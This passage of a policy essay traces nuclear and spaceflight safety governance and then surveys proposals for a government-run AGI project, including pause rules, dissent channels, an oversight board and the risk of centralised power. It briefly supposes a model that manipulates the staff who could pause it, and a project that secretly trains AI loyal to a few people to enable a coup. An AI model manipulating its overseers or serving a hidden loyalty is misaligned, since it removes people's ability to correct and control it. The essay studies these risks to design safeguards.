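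NASA set up an engineering and safety centre to run its own tests, and let technical authorities appeal outside the programmes they oversaw. It also inspected the heat shield in orbit on every later flight. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its chief safety officer both voted against launching *Discovery* because foam might still come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well.

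Griffin heard the objection and took public responsibility for the decision, which is far better than what happened in 1986. But the safety officer could only advise. A Navy programme manager who wanted to send a submarine to sea with an unproven valve would have needed the technical authority's consent.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the law required the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private nuclear power and to license it, which included refusing applications when necessary.

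In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to the US Atomic Energy Commission to build a reactor near Detroit. The commission's own expert committee advised that there was not yet enough evidence to be sure the reactor would be safe. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and kept the advice from the public. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, and part of the reactor's fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the blockage was not quite the accident the committee had worried about.

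The regulators also lacked their own research. The division that developed new reactors controlled the money for safety experiments, and by the late 1960s its head, Milton Shaw, cared most about a new type of reactor that would produce its own fuel. In small-scale tests of emergency cooling for ordinary reactors in 1970 and 1971, much of the water never reached the core. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's laboratories testified about doubts that the commission had left out of its official position.

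Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, and the Energy Department eventually took over the rest of the old commission's work.

People who think the split slowed nuclear power can point out that utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978 and ordered no more for decades. A regulator that is blamed when a reactor fails but gets no credit when one works has good reason to ask for another study. NuScale, which designs small reactors, waited about three and a half years for the NRC to review its first design, and says approval cost more than $500 million. France kept its regulator inside the industry ministry and built more than 50 reactors in about 25 years.

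But American projects were in trouble before 1975. Costs were already rising, and growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis. The old commission also caused delays. In 1971 a court found that it had largely ignored a new environmental law, and it issued almost no licences for about a year and a half while it rewrote its procedures. The first new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up seven years late, although its owners had held a licence since 2012. France also had a single state-owned utility that repeatedly built the same few designs, which probably mattered more than the regulator's place in government.

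The split very likely slowed the approval of new designs, but it explains only a small part of why American reactors took so long to build. Its safety benefit is hard to measure. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a valve stuck open, happened under the new regulator, the NRC. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the NRC did not spread the warning effectively.

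### The Energy Department authorises reactors again

In May 2025 President Trump moved part of reactor licensing back to an agency that promotes nuclear power, the Energy Department. The NRC still licenses commercial reactors, but the department had always been able to approve its own research reactors. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2025) explains that the order treats new reactors as research if they are under enough departmental control, even when private companies build them.

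Under the order, the energy secretary "shall approve at least three reactors", with the goal of a self-sustaining chain reaction, or criticality, in each by 4 July 2026. The order thus set a minimum number of approvals before anyone had reviewed a reactor. The department chose 11 projects from ten companies and offered them a faster review but no money.

A standard issued in August 2025 lets the department's Office of Nuclear Energy authorise the reactors itself, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank. The office therefore both promotes nuclear power and authorises reactors, as the old Atomic Energy Commission did. NPR (2025) reported that the office was short of reviewers and asked universities for volunteers to speed up the safety reviews. About 30 of the department's experts did the reviews, with around a dozen more on loan from the NRC. Each company also got a "Concierge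 Team" to keep its application moving, and the team's members reported directly to the secretary.

### Rules the public could not read

That autumn and winter the department rewrote its safety orders, the internal directives that set most of the detailed requirements for its reactors. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, compared more than a dozen new orders with the old ones and found that officials had cut over 750 pages, about two thirds of the total:

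| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
| Workers' radiation dose | As far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | Requirement removed |
| Critical safety systems | A named engineer responsible for each | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |

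The department shared the new orders with the companies but not with the public. The law requires it to ask for comments only on formal regulations, but it had published earlier orders in a database. It posted the new ones on a website of its Idaho office and told NPR so in late February, in reply to a Freedom of Information Act request. A spokesperson had described the early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to develop the rules. The copies NPR had seen in January were marked "Approved", according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

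Some of the cuts have respectable support. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Office of Nuclear Energy until 2024, told Brumfiel that operators had often applied the old radiation rule beyond what was reasonable and that it was worth reconsidering. But she wanted the loosening "exposed to public discussion". Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump dismissed in 2025, doubted that shorter rules would save time, because contractors had learned from the detailed ones how to comply. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* called the programme "a massive experiment in the deregulation of novel, untested nuclear facilities". The group has long criticised the industry, but several of these designs are indeed new.

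There was little reason to keep the rules secret, since they do not describe how to build a weapon and ten private companies already had them. Outside experts found possible problems within weeks of seeing them. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, noticed that a company following the softer wording on sewers might break the Clean Water Act, which still applies.

### What the companies had built by December

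The programme beat its target. Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy achieved criticality in June. A fourth company, Aalo Atomics, followed early on 4 July, eight months after breaking ground, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Huff had said that research reactors usually take at least two years to build. Oklo reached criticality in August at its own site in Texas (Department of Energy, *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality*, 2026).

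At least three of the first four were zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Such a test confirms the basic physics but provides little information about cooling or about how the fuel behaves after months at high temperature. It would not have revealed the xenon that stopped the first Hanford reactor. Power Magazine, reporting on Antares, quoted the view that the distinction "should not diminish what happened". That view is fair, because the companies had to make or buy nuclear fuel, build a reactor and get it approved in about a year.

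Radiant is going further with Kaleidos, a reactor that fits in a shipping container and is designed to produce 3 megawatts of heat. World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026) reported on 7 December that the department had authorised the reactor to start and that workers at Idaho National Laboratory had loaded about half the fuel. The plan is to raise the power in stages, ending with at least 150 hours at full power without an operator intervening.

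In February Radiant expected to start in the summer, but the department did not approve its final safety analysis until October. The company may have been late. The delay is still some evidence that officials were willing to let a project miss the date, though four others had met it by then.

### The department's defence

The Department of Energy says its new process for approving reactors keeps its safety standards and removes only unnecessary steps. The earlier guidance ran to more than 1,500 pages and required 17 steps before construction could begin, while the new process has 11 steps. The developer is responsible for safety, and the department checks the design. Before the Kaleidos reactor could start, reviewers interviewed its operators and watched them practise for emergencies.

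The reactors' small size also supports the department's case. A large commercial reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, a thousand times as much as Kaleidos, and a reactor run at zero power builds up very little radioactive waste that could escape. It would be wasteful to apply the same rules to these reactors as to a large commercial one.

Small reactors can still kill the people who work on them. In January 1961 three men died at the same Idaho site when SL-1, a small Army reactor also rated at 3 megawatts, surged in power after one of them pulled a control rod too far out. The Atomic Energy Commission had approved SL-1 itself, without an outside licence. People at the site already knew that its control rods sometimes stuck and that neutron-absorbing material in the core was crumbling. Modern designs avoid SL-1's worst flaw, that a single rod could set off the reaction, but the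 accident is a good reason to keep a named engineer in charge of each critical system.

The NRC still provides an outside check, because companies need its approval to sell reactors commercially. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a rule the NRC completed in October lets companies submit data from the department's tests, but they must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial version differs from the tested one. If the department's review missed something, the NRC can refuse the commercial version, but that would come too late to protect the people running the test reactor.

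The NRC is under pressure too. Another of the May 2025 orders required it to reorganise and overhaul its licensing rules, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). In August 2025 three House Democrats complained that the department's staff had "broken the firewall" between the two agencies, according to Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). The NRC still has its own experts and the legal power to say no, but its commissioners may find that power harder to use now that the president has dismissed one of them.

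## Designs for a single state-run AGI project

No government is publicly known to be building AGI itself. Since 2024, several people have described how the United States might do it. In 2026, the president and a prominent senator both suggested that the public should own part of the leading AI companies. The proposals differ on who would own the models and who could stop the work.

### A forecast and a recommendation

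The best-known forecast is *The Project*, an essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would agree to merge, perhaps under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

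Aschenbrenner argues that start-ups can't keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive should control what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He also argues that competition would tempt companies to skip safety work, whereas a government project with a clear lead could delay a training run to check a worrying result. He isn't confident that the government would manage this well, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

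Little of this had happened by December 2026. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions, and the Genesis Mission was a programme to use AI for science. But the government did show that it could step in suddenly when it caused two leading models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

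In its top recommendation of November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress, which it advises, to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The detailed proposals were less like the Manhattan Project, though the commission did want AI, cloud and data-centre companies to have the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies, much like the one Groves won in 1942. It also wanted long-term contracts for those companies. It did not say who would direct the work or who could stop it.

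### Public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 politicians talked more about owning AI companies than about running a state AGI project. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had argued that the public should own a 50% stake in the big AI companies.

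Sanders's bill, published on 18 June, would put a one-off 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million. *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税* (杨, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the government would get equal representation on the companies' boards and could block decisions that harm the public. The proceeds would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

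OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested a much smaller version, in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its equity to a US fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

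Neither a 5% stake nor half the board seats and a veto would create a state-run programme. The stake would earn the public some money but give officials almost no control. The board seats and veto would let officials stop a training run, but they would still need the other directors' agreement to start one.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with a large stake in AI companies would have a reason never to let them fail. It would also have a reason to regulate their safety leniently, because strict rules would reduce the value of its shares. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest.

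In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. The two bills fit together badly, since the public's fund would grow fastest if companies kept building the systems that the second bill would pause.

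### What the pooled chips could train

If a government project pooled the country's AI chips, it could train a much larger model than any company could. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the size of the largest run known at the time of writing, which trained xAI's Grok 3.

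They reached the figure in two ways. The first starts from money. At its peak, NASA received about 0.8% of US economic output, which would now be $244 billion a year. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The project spends that sum every year for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
2. A dollar buys 22 billion operations per second in the first year, and 30% more each year after that. The project ends up with 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
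3. It runs the chips for 100 days at 40% of their full speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed.

The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes that most of the chips in the United States go to one project. That gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a common Nvidia chip) and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think power would not be the main obstacle, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim it.

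The budget is generous compared with the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of the economy in its peak year, as did Apollo without NASA's other work. With half the money, the first method gives only 6 × 10²⁸. But the budget now looks modest next to company spending. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they planned a combined $500 billion or so of capital spending that year, much of it for AI. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales were about $194 billion in the year to January 2026, which makes Berg and Ho's forecast of $230 billion a year for American hardware look plausible as an average for 2025 to 2027.

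So a government would add little by spending more. It would mainly help by combining rivals' chips to work on one model. Berg and Ho think this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equivalent to about a year's progress. The companies would meanwhile lose chips they use to serve customers.

The end of 2027 now looks too early. A 100-day run finishing by then has to start by 22 September. A government that began in January would have less than nine months to get the legal power to take the chips, bring them together and do the trial runs that a much larger model needs. Accrediting an ordinary classified facility takes 12 to 18 months. Developers of leading models rarely publish how much computing they use, so it is hard to tell how far they have come on their own. At the fourfold annual growth Epoch AI had measured, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations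 around mid-2029.

### Reports that trigger themselves

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven measures to make such a project less dangerous, based partly on interviews with experts. She takes no position on whether the United States should run one. The first measure is a set of rules about who must report what.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list or they had increased "effective compute" by a set factor. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. On the way to a training run with 500 times the effective compute, a doubling rule would trigger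 eight reports, a fourfold rule four and a sixfold rule three. The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that triggers a pause, so that leaders have time to react.

The project's leaders could impose these rules by order or contract, but a law would last longer. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order that made companies report on their largest models.

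Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC for urgent warnings. CRITIC is a government system, set up in 1959, that sends critical intelligence to the president and other officials at the same time. In its first year it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could work well inside a secret project if contractors could send messages through it. It would not help if the people who understood a warning lacked permission to read it, as happened with the A-12 bomber's cost reports, so the project should name the recipients in its rules and clear them in advance.

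### A way to disagree

No list will cover every danger, so staff also need a way to object. Several agencies have "dissent channels", but many only make sure that a leader hears the complaint. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the procedure at the NRC, the civilian nuclear regulator. There, three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, examine a technical disagreement and decide it, and the objector can appeal. In an AGI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous.

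Objectors would find it hard to stay anonymous in a compartmentalised project. If only six people have seen a test result, a complaint about it has six possible authors. The panel would also need access to the compartment, and the objector's managers may control that access.

Legal protection for staff who use dissent channels is patchy. The government's Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers these channels. Contractors' staff are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it may be impossible to show that an AI danger is specific until it has done harm. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to name dissent channels in the law, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

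Congress would also have to deal with security clearances, because an engineer who loses one can't do the job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. The government has since banned the use of clearances to punish whistleblowers, but an employee usually has to complain first inside the same agency. The law protecting contractors' whistleblowers also excludes most work for intelligence agencies, whose contractors have separate protections. How safely staff could object would therefore depend on which agency ran the project.

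### Who could stop a training run

Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could call for a pause in a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. One senior person, on a rota, would carry out the pause, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called for the pause would have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Only the board could decide to resume after a serious alarm.

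Nervous staff or a saboteur might keep stopping the work, but the delay should be tolerable if each unjustified pause is short. If 1,000 people each stopped the run by mistake once every five years, a 100-day run would have about 55 false alarms. At an hour each, they would delay the run by a little over two days.

The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. The order would go through the same person on duty, because the data centre would have no outside network connection and so could not be halted remotely.

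The project would also pause automatically at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas before the *Challenger* launch and Starliner's crewed flight it fell on those who had doubts.

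Managers could write the staff's right to stop work into contracts, and the president already has authority over a federal project. But a president who ordered checkpoints could cancel them during a race, so they would need to be required by law. An order to stop reveals no secrets, so classification doesn't make stopping harder. Resuming is difficult because everyone who judges the safety case needs to see the model's most secret test results.

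### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian board of technical experts to vote on the safety cases. The board could forbid the project from training a larger model or using a new one for research, but it would not decide what the country did with AGI. Routine decisions would need a simple majority, and decisions that might be irreversible would need a supermajority.

The Manhattan Project had no comparable board. In 1945 its Interim Committee advised on the use of the bomb, but the four physicists who advised the committee were not members. Hastings-Woodhouse instead takes as a model the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, so the AGI board would also need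 binding powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

With five members and a two-thirds rule, a risky step would need four votes, so any two members could block it. No party could hold more than three seats, so none could approve such a step alone.

Congress would have to create the board and give it binding powers, and preferably its own budget. Even then, a president might replace members who resisted. Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, and a president could argue that the commander-in-chief's powers cover a military project.

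Board members would need the same access to buildings, data and staff as the contractors. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, so the government would have to choose and clear them before the project started. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. But a critic who joins the board gains access to the secrets and can no longer publish freely about them.

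### The other four features

| Feature | Purpose | Legal basis | Effect of classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors look for flaws in the safety methods. A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint | Congress would have to create a special inspector general | The defence secretary can stop an ordinary inspector's audit on security grounds, but must explain why to Congress |
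| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals and plans for crises such as stolen weights, threats of war or a coup | The president could set it up | Outsiders can't check a claim that a rival is close to AGI |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | A national laboratory could start now, though a treaty would need the Senate | Much of the work could be open to other countries |
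| Plan for automated research | Limits how far AI may speed up the project's own research | The board's founding law could make the limits binding | Only people with clearances could check the AI's work |

The geopolitics division would be separate from the people building AGI, because the builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inflated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful.

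The plan for automated research may be the hardest to carry out in secret. If AI makes the work 30 times faster, people may need 30 times as many hours to review it, and a secret project can't quickly hire more reviewers. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on how much AI speeds up the research. When the proposal appeared, AI matched human researchers only on tasks that took about two hours. Models have since improved so much that a project would need this limit from its first day.

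Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's. A project that followed these rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A pause would fit the proposal's aim of keeping the option to give up the race, but conflict with the commission's recommendation, whose whole purpose was to win it.

### One project or several

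Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They call it a rough research note and stress how uncertain they are.

Merging the Western developers would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competition also helps safety, because companies look for faults in one another's models and may publish safety research to appear responsible.

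The effect of a single project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead, and therefore more time to pause near the end of development. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own developers. If both countries speed up by a year, the American lead stays the same, but everyone has a year less to make the technology safe. It would also be politically hard to stop a project that Congress had funded to beat China.

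A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but rivals would also try harder to break in. If each of three companies has an independent 20% chance of losing its model weights, the chance that at least one does is 49%. A single project is safer only if its own risk stays below 49% despite the extra attacks. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralising to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal the weights and would have even more motivation to try.

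Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly about concentrated power. When there are several developers, each has a reason to sell its best models widely and the expertise to notice if another is cheating. A single project would have no rivals to give it that reason or notice its cheating, and it would work closely with the president. Its leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves, or secretly train them to be loyal to a few people, which might make a coup possible. Designers could add checks, such as letting many companies sell access to the models, but these would only be policies, which the project could drop once it was powerful enough. For this reason, they tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good.

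Aschenbrenner had already argued the opposite, that the checks on government are more reliable than those on AI labs. In his view, laws, courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have kept American governments in check for two centuries, while the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that nobody tries to restrain the government's nuclear arsenal by giving companies their own. He proposes that the Senate confirm the project's leaders.

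This answer is reasonable while the government depends on people. It is weaker for AGI, which could do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to do it. Secrecy weakens it further because it can keep even senior officials uninformed. Harry Truman was vice president during the Manhattan Project but learned its details only after becoming president.

Another argument for a single project, made by Hastings-Woodhouse, is that it could set one threshold for pausing without fear that a less careful company would overtake it. Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival overtook it. A regulator could impose the same threshold on several companies, but would have to be quick and well informed. Aschenbrenner doubts that any regulator could keep up once AI starts to improve itself.

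### How rivals might react

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke rival countries. A rival that expected the United States to gain permanent superiority would have good reason to act first. It could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that tried to dominate through AI could expect others to sabotage its project.

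A single project would give rivals an obvious target to attack. Nobody can hide a site that uses more power than New York, and if the government has announced a race, its rivals will know what the site is for. Private companies could also provoke an attack if they came close to superintelligence, but a rival would have to disable several of them. Hadshar and Davidson mention that a rival could also respond by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips the project would need.

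Hastings-Woodhouse accepts much of this danger. Under the plan, the geopolitics division would prepare for a nuclear-armed state to threaten military action. If the board halted the work for safety reasons, the United States would tell China, ideally with evidence, and propose a treaty. That would be much easier if the verification project had already produced something both sides trusted.

### The trouble with the comparison

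In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are sending AI policy in the wrong direction, but she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a dangerous model. In both cases one person has too much power. But the harm from a released model comes later than the damage from a launched weapon, through the many people who misuse the model. Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with such threats, and a race would leave it less. Her point about sole authority also applies to a state-run project, which would move the decision from several chief executives to one president unless it had a board that could refuse.

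The comparison with the Manhattan Project also overstates what the government owns. A commentator in the South China Morning Post wrote that Washington was the undisputed owner of the Manhattan Project but has become "a mere tenant" of the technology companies. Groves could build new plants because no private atomic industry existed. An AGI project would have to take or rent almost everything from companies that already have customers and shareholders.

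The historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a broader objection in *Against historic normalization*, arguing that people choose historical comparisons that comfort them, often without noticing. They know that the nuclear arms race did not end in a nuclear war, so comparing the current race to it implies that this one will turn out well too.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and argues that these lessons can inform AI policy even though the technologies differ greatly. This seems right for particular procedures, such as the NRC's way of settling technical disputes, which could work in an AI laboratory because it depends on how people behave under pressure and not on the physics of reactors. The case for racing to build AGI depends much more on AGI being like a nuclear bomb.

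### Other ways to organise the work

An Apollo-like programme would have a similar budget but much less secrecy. A civilian agency would set a public goal, Congress would approve its funding every year, and companies would build most of the parts. Berg and Ho's estimate assumes no particular level of secrecy, so it would apply here too. This openness would let outsiders see failures and demand changes, as they did after the Apollo fire. Unlike the Moon landing, however, AGI could be stolen and used against the United States, so the programme would still have to protect its model weights and probably some of its methods. It could publish its budget, its accidents and most of its safety research.

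Allied governments and companies could also build AGI in partnership. Aschenbrenner suggests a coalition of the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies, modelled on the secret 1943 agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to develop the atomic bomb together. Allies would bring researchers and control of the chip supply chain, and could restrain one another. But including them would also mean more people who might leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging of the atomic spies, came to Los Alamos with the British.

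Others prefer the model of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964. Its American member, Comsat, was a private company chartered by Congress that began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States could lead but not act alone. Intelsat launched its first satellite within a year. An AGI version would be harder to negotiate because, unlike Intelsat's founders, its members would be sharing a potential weapon.

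In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AGI in companies but spreading their ownership around the world. Anyone could buy shares, including the governments of rival countries, perhaps up to 20% each. The host government would set safety rules and could forbid a dangerous product, but it would promise not to seize the company. Rivals who owned part of the first AGI would have less reason to race or to sabotage it.

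Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to almost 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so if they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership today. That is a small improvement on a very unequal result. The coefficient also doesn't measure control, which could be distributed differently from ownership because some shares could carry 1,000 votes each.

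The plan's weak point is the government's promise not to seize the company. Bostrom suggests treaties, legal obstacles and data centres in several countries to make the promise credible. But a later Congress can repeal a law, and a government would probably break the promise if it thought AGI would decide a war. Rivals would know this when deciding whether to invest or build their own AGI.

Adam Thierer argues for continued private development in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (such as equity stakes or profit-sharing). Officials would have to choose which companies and technical ideas to support, whereas competing firms try many and drop the failures. Thierer would address AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation. The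 Soviet decision to copy IBM's computers shows how damaging an official choice can be when it commits a whole industry to one approach.

Private development has not usually stopped governments from getting the weapons they want. Governments buy ordinary chips, engines and software, and keep secret only the last steps of turning them into a missile or a fighter jet. This works when the parts are fairly harmless on their own. If a trained model were dangerous as soon as it existed, a government that waited until the last steps to impose secrecy would be too late.
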